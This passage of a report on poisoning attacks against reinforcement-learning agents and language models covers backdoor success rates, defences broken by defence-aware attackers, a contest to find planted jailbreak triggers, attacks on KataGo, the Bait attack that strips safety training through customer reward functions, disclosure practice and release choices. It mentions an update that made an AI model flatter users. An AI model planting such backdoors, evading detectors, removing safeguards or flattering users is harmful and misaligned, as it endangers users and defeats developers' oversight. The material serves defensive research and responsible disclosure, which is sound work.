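Rathbun and colleagues tested all three attacks on seven tasks, keeping the false rewards within the natural range. The table shows how often the trained agent took the attacker's action when it saw the trigger.

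| Task | Training steps poisoned | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Merging onto a motorway | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |
| Steering a robotic car | 0.1% | 54.0% | 87.0% | 100% |

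Rathbun and colleagues warn that the failure of older attacks under these limits could give developers "a false sense of security". They are clearly right for some tasks. Breakout was never safe, because a player can often stand still for several steps without losing anything, so the attacker has very little to outweigh. In Frogger and Pacman, the older attacks succeeded between 43 and 49 percent of the time when the attacker poisoned only 0.1 percent of the steps, although both games look well protected in the table. Nobody could have identified the safe games by looking at the rewards alone.

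In the network and motorway tasks, by contrast, the older attacks stayed below 6 percent at both poisoning rates tested, so the limits were working until the new attack got past them. The paper therefore corrected a false belief about most of the tasks and removed a working protection from these two.

The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the new attack depends on falsifying the agent's recorded actions. When Rathbun and colleagues left out that step in the network task, the attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. A developer could keep a separate, protected log of the agent's actions and compare it with the training data. This wouldn't have stopped the attack on Breakout, but it would interfere with the step that made the attack succeed elsewhere. In the motorway task, the attacker could never impose a penalty because all the rewards are positive, and Rathbun and colleagues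 suggest that a task's design might itself limit backdoors.

### A defence that failed twice

TrojDRL prompted work on defences. In 2022, Bharti and colleagues published a method that cleans what the agent sees and tested it on a TrojDRL backdoor. The method learns from clean examples which patterns normally appear on the screen and filters out the rest. In Breakout, it removed the backdoor's trigger, a white square in the corner of the screen that normal play never produces.

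Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, then tried a trigger that looks like part of the game, a gap in the wall of tiles where the rules never produce one. The filter did not remove this trigger, and running it took several days, longer than training the agent.

A year later, Rathbun and colleagues broke the same defence in another way. They ran the filter, saw that it left a trace of their trigger on the screen, and trained the agent to respond to the trace. The filter had reduced the success rate of their ordinary trigger to 18 percent while the agent still played well, but they found no filter setting that stopped the defence-aware version without ruining the agent's play.

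Vyas and colleagues also proposed a replacement that looks for signs of a trigger in the agent's neural network instead of on the screen. They trained simple classifiers only on clean episodes, so the defender needs no example of the attack. In a small grid world where the agent must avoid lava, the trigger was a cross of lava squares. The classifiers caught up to 92 percent of the episodes containing it, with 3 percent false alarms.

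If only one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, those figures imply about 30 false alarms for every real one. Vyas and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could hand control to a person whenever the alarm sounds, but at that rate the person would soon stop trusting the alarm. The detector also has not been tested against the kind of attacker who beat the filter, one who trains the agent to keep its internal activity looking normal when the trigger appears.

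### Guarantees against poisoned rewards

Papers on reward poisoning attacks have led to proofs as well as experiments. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* contains the defence from the earlier example, where an agent that chose each of two actions half the time was sure of earning 0.8. In larger environments, the method guarantees that the agent's true score will be at least as high as the score it calculates from the poisoned rewards. In a chain of four states, the attacker's target policy had a true score of −0.42, the defended agent scored 0.03, and the best possible policy scored 0.34. The defence therefore recovered about 60 percent of the score lost to the attack.

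To use the defence, the defender has to guess an upper limit on the margin by which the attacker makes the target policy look better than the alternatives. In the two-action example, the attacker made action B look better than action A by 0.1. A defender who assumes a margin of at most 0.05 will conclude that nobody has touched the rewards, pick B and earn 0.6, just like an agent with no defence. The paper contains a proof that the defended agent adopts the attacker's policy whenever the limit is too low.

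Setting the limit too high can also lower the agent's reward. If nobody interfered and the true rewards are 0.75 for A and 0.85 for B, an agent that splits its choices evenly earns an average of 0.8, when it could have earned 0.85 by always choosing B. The agent can't tell from the rewards alone whether anyone interfered.

An attacker who knows about the defence can exploit this. If the defender's limit is 0.2, the attacker can make B look better by 0.3, which means changing each reward by 0.35 instead of 0.25. The defence then does nothing. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, note that larger margins require larger changes to the rewards, and leave the contest between attacker and defender to future work. Their main experiments used environments with 9 and 18 states. The earlier attack papers did help produce a defence with a proof, but the proof holds only while the attacker's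 margin stays below the defender's limit.

### A competition to find planted backdoors

The backdoor that Rando and Tramèr planted through human feedback led to a public contest to detect such backdoors. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest, which offered $7,000 in prizes. The organisers trained five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters each and planted a different secret phrase in each one that switched off the model's refusals when added to a harmful request. Contestants had to find phrases that made the answers as harmful as possible, as scored by a reward model the organisers had trained on clean data.

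Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The average score, summed over the five models, was 12.0 with no phrase and −37.7 with the planted phrases, where lower means more harmful. The best team reached −33.4 and the second −29.7. Seven teams found phrases that clearly weakened the models, while the other five achieved little or nothing. One contestant recovered one of the phrases exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

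This is better than one might expect given how many phrases are possible, but the conditions helped the searchers. The organisers had poisoned 25 percent of the training data, five times the rate at which the original attack worked reliably. They also gave hints about the phrases a month before the deadline. Most importantly, the two best teams compared the five models with one another. Because all five had started from the same base model, the words in a secret phrase stood out as those whose internal representations differed most between models. A company that suspects a backdoor usually has only one model, so it can't make this comparison. The third-placed team did not compare the models and scored −20.4.

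The best team also found a phrase for one model that worked better than the planted one and had nothing in common with it. This discovery is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model can be unlocked, but it is a problem for one who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the training data, because a phrase that unlocks a model may have nothing to do with any planted backdoor.

Rando and colleagues released the models and data so that others could continue the work. They were unsure whether the contest had been worth the effort and asked whether such competitions add much to frontier research.

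### Flipped preference labels

The most direct response to an attack in this field comes from the researchers who designed it. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang and colleagues tested their defence, which removes the most dangerous comparisons or gives them less weight, against their own attack.

The experiment used 160,000 comparisons from a public data set, and the attacker flipped 30 percent of them. Each result is the distance between the trained policy and one trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons, the distance was 0.155 with ordinary training. Removing comparisons cut it to 0.018, and reducing their weight cut it to 0.064.

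That is a large improvement, but this attacker flips the same comparisons that the defence removes. A second attacker used the targeted method from the earlier attack paper, which chooses labels according to the direction in which they push the model. Against this attacker, the researchers compared their defence with ordinary training plus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. With the penalty alone, the distance was 0.1296. Also removing comparisons reduced it to 0.1176, a 9.3 percent improvement, while reducing their weight instead gave a 4.9 percent improvement.

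Neither attacker planned around the defence. An attacker who did could easily work out which comparisons it would remove and flip others instead, because the calculation doesn't depend on the labels. The researchers' proof covers this case, because it holds whichever labels are flipped, up to a number K that the defender sets in advance. If the attacker flips more than K, the guarantee doesn't apply.

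The proof does not always guarantee that the defence helps. Suppose an attacker can flip 50 of 1,000 comparisons, and that 50 of the comparisons are very influential, with a score of 1 each, while the rest have a score of 0.1. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average pull on the model by at most 50 × 1/1,000 = 0.05. After the defender removes the 50 influential comparisons, the limit falls to 50 × 0.1/950, or about 0.005. But the removed comparisons may all have been honest, and losing them also shifts the model. The paper's formula allows for a shift of up to 0.055 from this alone, which is more than the attacker could have caused without the defence.

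The real loss will often be smaller than the formula allows, so the defence can still be worth using, but only experiments can show when. In further tests on three data sets, versions of the defence that included the penalty did better than ordinary training when the attacker flipped 20 to 30 percent of the labels. With fewer flips, discarding honest data and holding the model back could do more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues describe 30 percent as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. If real attackers control far fewer labels, a developer may do better without this defence. The defence dates from October 2026, so it is too early to judge whether developers will adopt it.

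### The Go programs

Attacks on Go programs have a longer record of fixes and new tests. The attacker plays against the finished program without interfering with its training, so these are not poisoning attacks. But the programs learned by reinforcement learning, and the researchers who published the attack later tested the fixes.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversarial policy, a player that learns only to beat one opponent. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. The first version tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training this version took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

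Wang and colleagues fixed this with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could still affect the result, and then repeated the attack. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then failing to defend it from capture. It won 95.7 percent of games against the repaired program when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. Against the version without the rule, it still won 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. The attacker otherwise played Go very badly and lost to human amateurs.

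KataGo's developer responded quickly. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games against itself began from positions based on the attack. Online players found further variations of the ring, and the developer added those too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the retrained program and two fixes of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the table, "search" is the number of positions the program examined before each move.

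| Program | Attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no fix | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on the newer attacks too | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
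| After nine rounds of attack and repair | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The win rates are comparable only when the program searches the same number of positions, because more search usually helps it. At 4,096 positions, the attacker won 97 percent of games before the fix, and 47 percent and then 65 percent after it. That is some progress, but a superhuman program should hardly ever lose to opponents like these.

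In the nine rounds, a more ambitious defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training the program to beat it. By the end, the program beat all the earlier attackers and lost only a few percent of games to those it had trained against. They then trained a new attacker that had not trained against the intermediate versions, using less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the program. It won 81 percent of games, again with a ring, although it did worse when the program searched more. Humans find the various rings similar and about equally easy to defend against, but the program seems to have learned each one separately.

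The last fix Tseng and colleagues tried was a different type of neural network, in case the old type was bad at recognising rings. The new program also lost to ring attacks. They suspect the training method is the problem instead, because a program that only plays against itself rarely encounters strange play.

Go therefore meets two of the three conditions. A developer answered the attack within weeks and put the fix into a program that people use, but the fix did not survive defence-aware attacks. The repaired KataGo still never lost to the original attacker, so anyone who only copied the published attack would have failed. If the main danger of a paper is that unskilled people will copy it, a fix that stops only the published version removes much of that danger. It does less against skilled people, who can train a new attacker. A human expert was also able to imitate the newer attacks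 at the board.

### Harder problems and weaker tests

Defences should be easy to build in Go, because everyone agrees who won and the attacker can only make legal moves. Defenders of language models have neither advantage. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expect progress on language models to be even slower. They point out that researchers have spent a decade trying to protect image classifiers from tiny changes to a picture, which is a much simpler problem, and still haven't solved it.

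They also describe difficulties specific to poisoning. An attacker may want a model to spread misinformation or give harmful advice, but neither goal has a definition exact enough to measure success. Developers train a language model in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite what an attacker planted in an earlier one. To measure an attack properly, researchers should train the same model with and without the poisoned data, but one training run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars. Researchers may therefore test both an attack and the defence against it only on small models, and neither result necessarily holds for a large one.

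Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack than older ones on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, which is what a determined attacker looks for. The Go results fit this view, since KataGo became stronger at ordinary Go but could still be beaten in absurd ways.

Reward poisoning also includes small, exactly defined problems of the kind Rando and colleagues recommend. The lower threshold that Zhang and colleagues proved for false rewards holds against all attackers, including those who know about the defence, so nobody needs to test it against new attacks. Rando and colleagues also want authors to say whether they are studying a real security weakness or trying to understand how learning systems fail. A theorem about small environments can improve that understanding without leading to a defence for any product, and it is fairer to judge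 it by that aim.

Reviewers don't reliably catch weak defences either. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) examines a defence for image classifiers from a paper that a leading security conference had accepted. That paper reported over 60 percent accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure was impossible, because such an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, and no classifier can then do better than 10 percent on ten digits.

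Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code and the defence's accuracy fell to zero. Its developers added a new component, and another one-line change broke that. A third version, with much larger changes, failed in the same way. By then Carlini had broken more than 30 published defences. This is one researcher's experience with image classifiers, and he picks defences that look weak, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all defences fail. But it does show that a defence can pass review at a good conference without protecting anything.

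### What citations and missing incidents can show

An attack paper's citation count doesn't show whether it helped defenders, because it includes citations made for any purpose. The 2025 backdoor attack cites SleeperNets as the method to outperform, and SleeperNets cites TrojDRL for the same reason. Yang and colleagues cite earlier preference attacks to show that the threat is real before presenting a stronger one. Even a defence paper may cite an attack only in a list of known threats. To learn whether an attack helped, a reader has to check whether defence papers used its threat model, what they tested, and whether anyone has since tried to break the defences.

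This kind of check is easier in software security, where vendors date their patches and defenders keep records of attacks on particular flaws, so one can compare what happened before and after a disclosure. The Go case comes close to that, since the attack was published in November 2022 and a fix in training followed a month later. For a poisoned feedback system, there may be no dated patch. A company that starts to limit how much each account's votes count has no obvious reason to announce it, and an announcement could help people evade the limit.

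Incidents are just as hard to count. Neither Tay nor the GPT-4o update that made OpenAI's model flatter users is a confirmed example of reward poisoning, but that doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

A successful attack may be hard to notice, and companies that do notice one may prefer not to disclose it. Suppose ten attacks succeed in a year, and each has a 5 percent chance of being both discovered and made public by the victim. The chance that none becomes public is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the public record would most likely look the same as if there had been no attacks.

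The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence of whether attacks are common or rare until someone knows how many attacks defenders would detect. A company could measure this for its own system by having staff plant false votes in a test copy of the training data and counting how many its checks detect.

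## Telling the people affected before publication

Unless researchers warn a company about a weakness in its feedback system before they publish, the company can't fix it before attackers read about it. The usual process for giving this warning, coordinated disclosure, suits an attack on one company's product, but much of it doesn't work for an attack on a learning method that anyone can use.

### From report to publication

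Suppose researchers find that people with ordinary accounts can plant false votes in the data that trains a chatbot. The chatbot's users would suffer from the attack but can't prevent it, so the researchers write to the company that collects the votes, which can. They describe the weakness, explain how to reproduce it and say when they hope to publish. They agree on a delay with the company, which changes how it screens votes. The researchers then repeat the attack to check that it no longer works, and publish.

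Outsiders can test whether a company blocks new false votes, but this checks only part of the repair. The company may still be running a model that learned from old false votes, and only the company can find out which of its models trained on the suspect votes and retrain them.

Some conferences recommend how long before publication researchers should report a weakness. Financial Cryptography and Data Security 2026's *Ethics and Etiquette*, which draws on the rules of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, suggests 45 to 90 days. The organisers accept longer delays only in exceptional cases, for example when a company gives convincing evidence that the weakness was previously unknown and that it needs more time to roll out a fix. A company that had to retrain a large model might qualify.

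Under the same rules, authors may submit a paper before they have warned anyone, as long as the submitted version explains in detail what they have done or plan to do. That is reasonable while only reviewers can read the paper. But many machine-learning researchers also post their papers online around the time they submit them, and attackers can read the posted version. Authors who do this should count the 45 days back from the posting date.

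Other security conferences treat disclosure as part of research ethics. ACM CCS mentions responsible disclosure in its 2026 instructions for the ethics section. For its 2026 security symposium, USENIX rejected papers without reading them if they lacked an ethics discussion. In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX only recommends including one.

### Weaknesses that nobody owns

The Financial Cryptography rule applies to weaknesses in deployed systems, so it gives little guidance to researchers who publish an attack on a general learning rule. Q-learning has no vendor to notify, and nobody keeps a list of the organisations that use it, many of which have no reason to mention it in public. Even a developer who received a warning might have no patch to install.

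Warning everyone who might be affected would also make the weakness hard to keep secret. If researchers told 20 companies, and each had a 2 percent chance of leaking the report before the agreed date, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. After a leak, companies that hadn't been warned would be worse off than if the researchers had published, since attackers might know about the weakness before they did.

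Delaying publication to warn people privately makes sense if they could do something useful with the warning that they couldn't do equally well after reading the paper. Zhang and colleagues proved thresholds that designers can apply as soon as the paper appears, so a private warning would not have helped. If they had instead found that a popular training library let outsiders rewrite rewards, a delay would have been worthwhile because the library's maintainers could have fixed the code before publication.

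Even when nobody owns the method, somebody usually controls a place where attackers could use it.

| Whom to tell | What they could do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of a training library | Add checks on rewards and warn users in the next release | Make people update old copies |
| Provider of a training service | Screen the rewards customers supply and close accounts | Control models that customers have downloaded |
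| Laboratory that trains on users' votes | Limit each account's influence and retrain | Protect other companies' products |
| Owner of a public data set | Correct the data and help users detect altered copies | Recall copies already in use |
| Coordinating or national body | Pass a report to several companies and set a common date | Write the fix |

Library maintainers are probably the most neglected of these groups. They could add two simple protections from the work on backdoors: a check for rewards outside the possible range and a protected log of the agent's actions. Neither stops every attack, but developers who have never read a paper on reward poisoning would get both with an ordinary update.

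A coordinating body is most useful when several companies share a weakness and the researcher can identify only some of them. CERT/CC coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also takes reports. If the result is a theorem about small environments, there may be nobody worth telling, and the researcher can say so in the paper and publish.

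### Bait: an attack on a commercial service

Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) had a vendor they could tell before publishing *Bait*. *Bait* examines services that train language models for customers by reinforcement learning. The customer supplies the reward function, a program that scores the model's answers, and the provider runs the training. A customer who rewards harmful answers can undo the safety training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. The researchers showed this on Tinker, a service run by Thinking Machines Lab, and put the cost at as little as $20.

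This is a borderline case of reward poisoning because the attacker is a customer who writes the rewards openly, as the service allows, and doesn't tamper with anyone else's. The victims are the provider, whose safety measures fail, and anyone the customer later targets with the altered model.

Huang and colleagues also propose a defence, which gives the paper its name. During training, the provider mixes some harmful answers in with the model's answers and has the customer's reward function score them all. It then subtracts the average score of the model's answers from the average score of the planted ones. Suppose the planted answers average 0.9 and the model's own 0.2. The difference of 0.7 suggests that the customer is rewarding harm, so the provider reverses the scores to keep the model from learning from them. If the customer is rewarding correct arithmetic, the planted answers might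 average 0 and the model's own 0.6. The difference is then −0.6, and training continues as normal.

Early in training, the defence raises false alarms in up to 75 percent of harmless cases. A model that can't yet do its task and the planted answers both score 0, so the difference between their scores isn't negative and the alarm goes off. These false alarms do little damage, because reversing scores that are all 0 changes nothing.

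In simulated attacks on openly available models, a harmfulness score averaged over three tests rose from 4.8 to 25.1 without the defence and to 5.6 with it. In two other tests, the models' performance on legitimate tasks fell by about 1 percent. The defence made training 3.8 percent slower and increased memory use by 46.7 percent, which a provider with many customers would notice.

Huang and colleagues also tested a defence-aware attack, in which the customer tries to recognise the planted answers and stop rewarding them. The customer couldn't reliably tell the planted answers from the model's own harmful ones, so it withheld reward from both. The defence missed up to about 30 percent of harmful cases, compared with about 5 percent before, but the model did not become significantly more harmful. The attack worked better when the provider planted fewer answers. This is more testing than many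 defences get before publication, although the researchers designed the attack themselves and leave other defence-aware attacks to future work.

### What the Bait researchers said about ethics

In their ethics section, Huang and colleagues say their work should benefit three groups. Service providers could detect harmful reward functions before customers use the resulting models, researchers would get a realistic threat model and a way to test defences, and users would get safer customised models. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the work is dual-use and assess it against the principles of the Menlo Report, a guide to ethics in computer security research.

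They list two harms, which are that criminals could misuse the paper and that providers could face extra costs. They don't count the people a criminal might attack with an altered model as affected, although the abstract warns that such a model could help with real attacks. Those people have the most to lose and no way to protect themselves, so leaving them out may make the balance of benefit and harm look better than it is.

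The researchers say they used no human participants or private data, ran the attack on Tinker as a controlled test, and deleted the harmful model afterwards. They conclude that the benefits of publication outweigh the risks because the threat is new, few defences exist, and the paper includes a tested defence. They concede that they can't remove the risk of misuse.

They also release their code, including the program that attacks Tinker through its ordinary interface, the general attack, the defence, the defence-aware attack and scripts that reproduce the simulations. Deleting the model therefore doesn't stop someone with the code from trying to make another, either on Tinker, if the provider hasn't blocked the attack, or on a downloaded model.

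In the version dated 13 November 2026, Huang and colleagues write that "we will disclose such vulnerability to service providers before its publication". They give no date for the warning and report no reply, so it is unclear whether the providers had time to respond.

The researchers may have warned the providers before they posted the paper, even though it promises the warning in the future tense. Authors often write an ethics section for reviewers long before a paper appears, and rules like those of Financial Cryptography let them describe steps they only plan to take. The paper's section on released material still links to an anonymous copy of the code, of the kind authors use to hide their names from reviewers, while the abstract links to a public copy. The promise may date from the same draft as the anonymous link.

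A reader can't tell whether Thinking Machines Lab heard about the attack before the code came out. The researchers could have settled this with a sentence saying whom they told, when, and whether the recipient changed anything.

### What a warning could have changed

Thinking Machines Lab already knew that users can strip out a model's safety training, so a model's refusals don't provide lasting protection. The company acknowledges this in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains why it released its Inkling models for anyone to download. It had trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, tested them for dangerous abilities, and concluded that releasing the models would probably add no material risk beyond that from models already available.

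A private warning could not affect the copies of Inkling on other people's computers. The company describes this kind of release as irreversible, and people who train a model at home don't have to use the Bait defence.

The company has more control on Tinker because it runs the training itself, and it lists monitoring use, maintaining guardrails and withdrawing access as advantages of doing so. A few weeks' notice would have given it time to look for customers already doing this and to test the defence before code written for its service became public. Other companies that offer similar training would have needed the same notice.

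Thinking Machines Lab also funds outside research on the problem. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per project and lists safety training that survives later tampering among its suggested topics. But the *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) require researchers to get the company's written approval before publishing work that uses its materials or mentions it. This lets the company block publication, whereas coordinated disclosure only delays it. A researcher who expects to find flaws in Tinker should try to negotiate a fixed deadline before accepting the credits.

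### Finding the right address

AI companies often have one channel for reporting security flaws and another for problems with a model's behaviour. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers technical flaws in the company's systems but "does not cover model safety", which has a separate contact. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) likewise excludes adversarial testing of models and gives another address for safety problems and jailbreaks. OpenAI takes reports of security flaws and pays for some of them through a bug bounty.

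Reward poisoning fits this division badly. Breaking into the database where a company stores its votes is clearly a security matter, but an attacker like the one in Hillel and colleagues' experiments doesn't break into anything, and the harm appears later in how the model behaves towards other people. A security team could reasonably call this a model problem, and a model safety team could call it account abuse. The safest course is to write to both teams and tell each that the other has been contacted.

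Companies that receive a report also tend not to pass it on to others affected. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security report within three business days, but asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several companies to report it to each one separately.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. It found that many AI researchers didn't know these systems existed, and that people who did often couldn't tell what each one accepted. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight coordinated with other organisations in some way, but the paper found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

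Recipients told the researchers that they need to know whether a flaw is already public or soon will be, because this affects how urgently they treat it. Only two of the 12 forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, include this question. Anyone planning to publish an attack paper should therefore state the planned publication date at the top of the report, even if the form doesn't request it.

In response, Longpre and colleagues built a system, also called FLARE-AI. It accepts reports of every kind of AI flaw, as they had proposed in 2025. The person reporting a flaw fills in one form, with 6 required fields and up to 30 in all, and can send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The answers to early questions, such as whether the flaw has already hurt anyone and whether a malicious person could use it, determine which later questions appear. People can also download the report and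 send it themselves, and the system doesn't store reports centrally.

The system proposed by Longpre and colleagues sends flaw reports to known recipients. It would have suited a paper like *Bait*, which concerns a type of service that several companies could offer. It helps less with a poisoned data set that hundreds of developers have copied, because it can't discover who used the data, so Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through shared training data to future work. They consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions of the system, but they haven't yet measured whether companies fix flaws any faster. They also warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

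### Legal risks for researchers

A researcher who tests an attack on a live service may also be breaking the law. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) warned that testing the security of any working system could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

The act forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the authorisation they have, but it doesn't define "without authorization". US courts were divided on its meaning, as Narayanan (2020) explains in *Research summary*. On a broad reading, breaking a website's terms of service may be an offence. On the narrow reading, which Kumar and colleagues favoured, a person commits an offence only by getting past a technical barrier. They expected the Supreme Court to choose the narrow reading and thought this would make researchers less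 afraid to test machine-learning systems.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer didn't exceed his authorised access when he used his own valid login to look up a number plate for money, because he was entitled to use that database. The ruling is reassuring for a researcher who only sends unusual questions to a chatbot, but less so for one who poisons it, because another part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending it information. A prosecutor could argue that sending false votes to a live training system does this, even from a valid account.

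Prosecutors have since become less of a worry. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes a US Justice Department policy of May 2022, under which government lawyers "should decline prosecution" when the evidence shows good-faith security research. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue, and it doesn't protect researchers in other countries.

Xiao and Sellars (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, agree that the risks under hacking law, copyright law and terms of service have become clearer and in some respects smaller. They point to a different risk for research that involves deception, as preference poisoning often does. A researcher who opens several accounts under invented names and votes dishonestly is deceiving the company, even if the purpose is good.

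Contracts are the most immediate problem. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* forbids customers to bypass the service's safety measures. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) let the company suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules, and require the customer to cover legal claims arising from the models they train. Their list of forbidden uses has no exception for research. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also bars removing Inkling's safety measures to produce forbidden content. Thinking Machines Lab has publicly encouraged safety researchers to use Tinker to study the risks of fine-tuning, so it may well welcome an experiment like the one in *Bait*, but a researcher would be relying on its goodwill.

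Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage such work by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. Losing an account can end a university group's project if it depends on one company's service, even without a lawsuit.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take action against researchers who follow its rules. Thinking Machines Lab promises not to sue people who test its security in good faith, and to make it known that it authorised their work if someone else sues them. In return, researchers must use only their own accounts or ones they have permission to use, take no more data than they need, and keep their findings confidential until both sides agree on disclosure.

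These promises are part of the policy that excludes model safety, so someone who finds a security flaw in Tinker's login page is better protected than someone who shows that a customer's reward function can undo safety training, though the second finding may matter more to the public. Anthropic's safe harbour has a similar gap, since it covers research under a policy that excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic also decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

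In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty schemes, announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which is meant to close this gap. It is a standard promise that organisations can adopt to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. CyberScoop reports that it builds on the Justice Department's policy and extends similar protection to people who study AI safety and unintended behaviour. It protects a researcher only if the company that owns the system has adopted it.

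Researchers can avoid most of these risks by training their own copy of an open model, as they did in nearly all the preference poisoning experiments described so far. They can then submit false votes without anyone's permission, and no real user receives a corrupted answer, but the results are weaker evidence about commercial systems. If the paper depends on showing that a real service is vulnerable, the researcher should get the company's written permission before the experiment and agree on a publication date in the same letter.

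## Choosing which code, data and models to release

Once the people who can fix a weakness know about it, researchers have to decide what to release. They can report that an attack works without explaining the method, or explain the method without releasing the code. Shevlane and Dafoe list basic results, detailed results, code, data sets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools as things an AI researcher can release separately, and they expect each to benefit different people.

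### What each part adds

The table applies a similar list to reward poisoning. The last column is about an attacker with little skill, because an expert could rebuild most of the items from a description of the method.

| What the authors release | What a defender can do with it | What an unskilled attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | Judge the threat and decide what to look for | The idea |
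| The method | Work out which systems are exposed and design a defence | Little, without an AI agent to write the code |
| Attack code | Repeat the result and test a defence against it | Most of the programming |
| Poisoned data | Check whether a filter catches it | Ready-made votes or documents, but no way to submit them |
| A poisoned model | Test backdoor detectors without paying for training | A corrupted model to pass off as a clean one |
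| A tool aimed at a named service | Check that service quickly | Nearly everything except an account |

Sometimes defenders need only the finding. After Souly and colleagues reported how few documents a backdoor needs, developers could look for small groups of suspicious documents without seeing the ones used in the experiment.

A defender who wants to test a filter against the attack needs more than the paper. The *RECLAIM* tests suggest that AI agents have more trouble reproducing papers without the code. Honest developers use the same agents as attackers, so withholding code probably slows both.

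Authors can also release only part of their code. Carlini needed the evaluation code to show so easily that a defence for image classifiers was worthless. Authors should therefore nearly always release defences and the programs that test them, even if they withhold the scripts that attack a real service. Huang and colleagues released both kinds of code with *Bait*, although other researchers could have tested the defence using the simulations on openly available models, without the program that attacks Tinker.

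The program that chose the poisoned data is usually riskier to release than the data. The comparisons that Pathmanathan and colleagues chose for Llama 2 would probably do less damage to other models, but anyone with a copy of another model and its training data could run the selection program on them.

Releasing poisoned models mostly helps defenders. The ones that Rando and Tramèr released save other researchers from having to train their own, and someone who wants to poison a company's model gains little from having a different model that is already poisoned. The main danger is that a copy loses its label and someone uses it without knowing it is poisoned.

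Keeping the code private may only delay misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe note that publishing an attack without practical tools often prompts further work that makes it easier to use.

### Ways to limit a release

The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, published a white paper with six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals for publishing AI research responsibly. In its working guide for authors, the organisation describes how they can limit a release by varying when material comes out, who receives it, which parts they include and what the licence permits. It thinks most research should be as open as possible, and it expects these limits to make misuse slower and less convenient but not to prevent it permanently.

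Authors who delay release can set a date or wait for an event, such as a repair or news that another group is about to publish. They can also release weaker versions first, or set a date to reconsider. Waiting for a repair makes sense when the flaw is in one company's feedback system. Nobody can issue a repair for Q-learning, so an author who waits for one has in effect decided never to publish.

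Authors who delay publication can also lose credit for the discovery. The Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of the finished paper. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the hash, but once the paper appears, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the authors had already written it when they posted the hash.

Access on request suits poisoned data and models, which people who build detectors need but the general public doesn't. Deciding whom to trust is difficult because anyone can claim to be working on defences, and checking those claims takes time. Authors who turn people down may also be accused of gatekeeping. A licence that forbids harmful use is easier to set up, but it won't stop people who are willing to break it.

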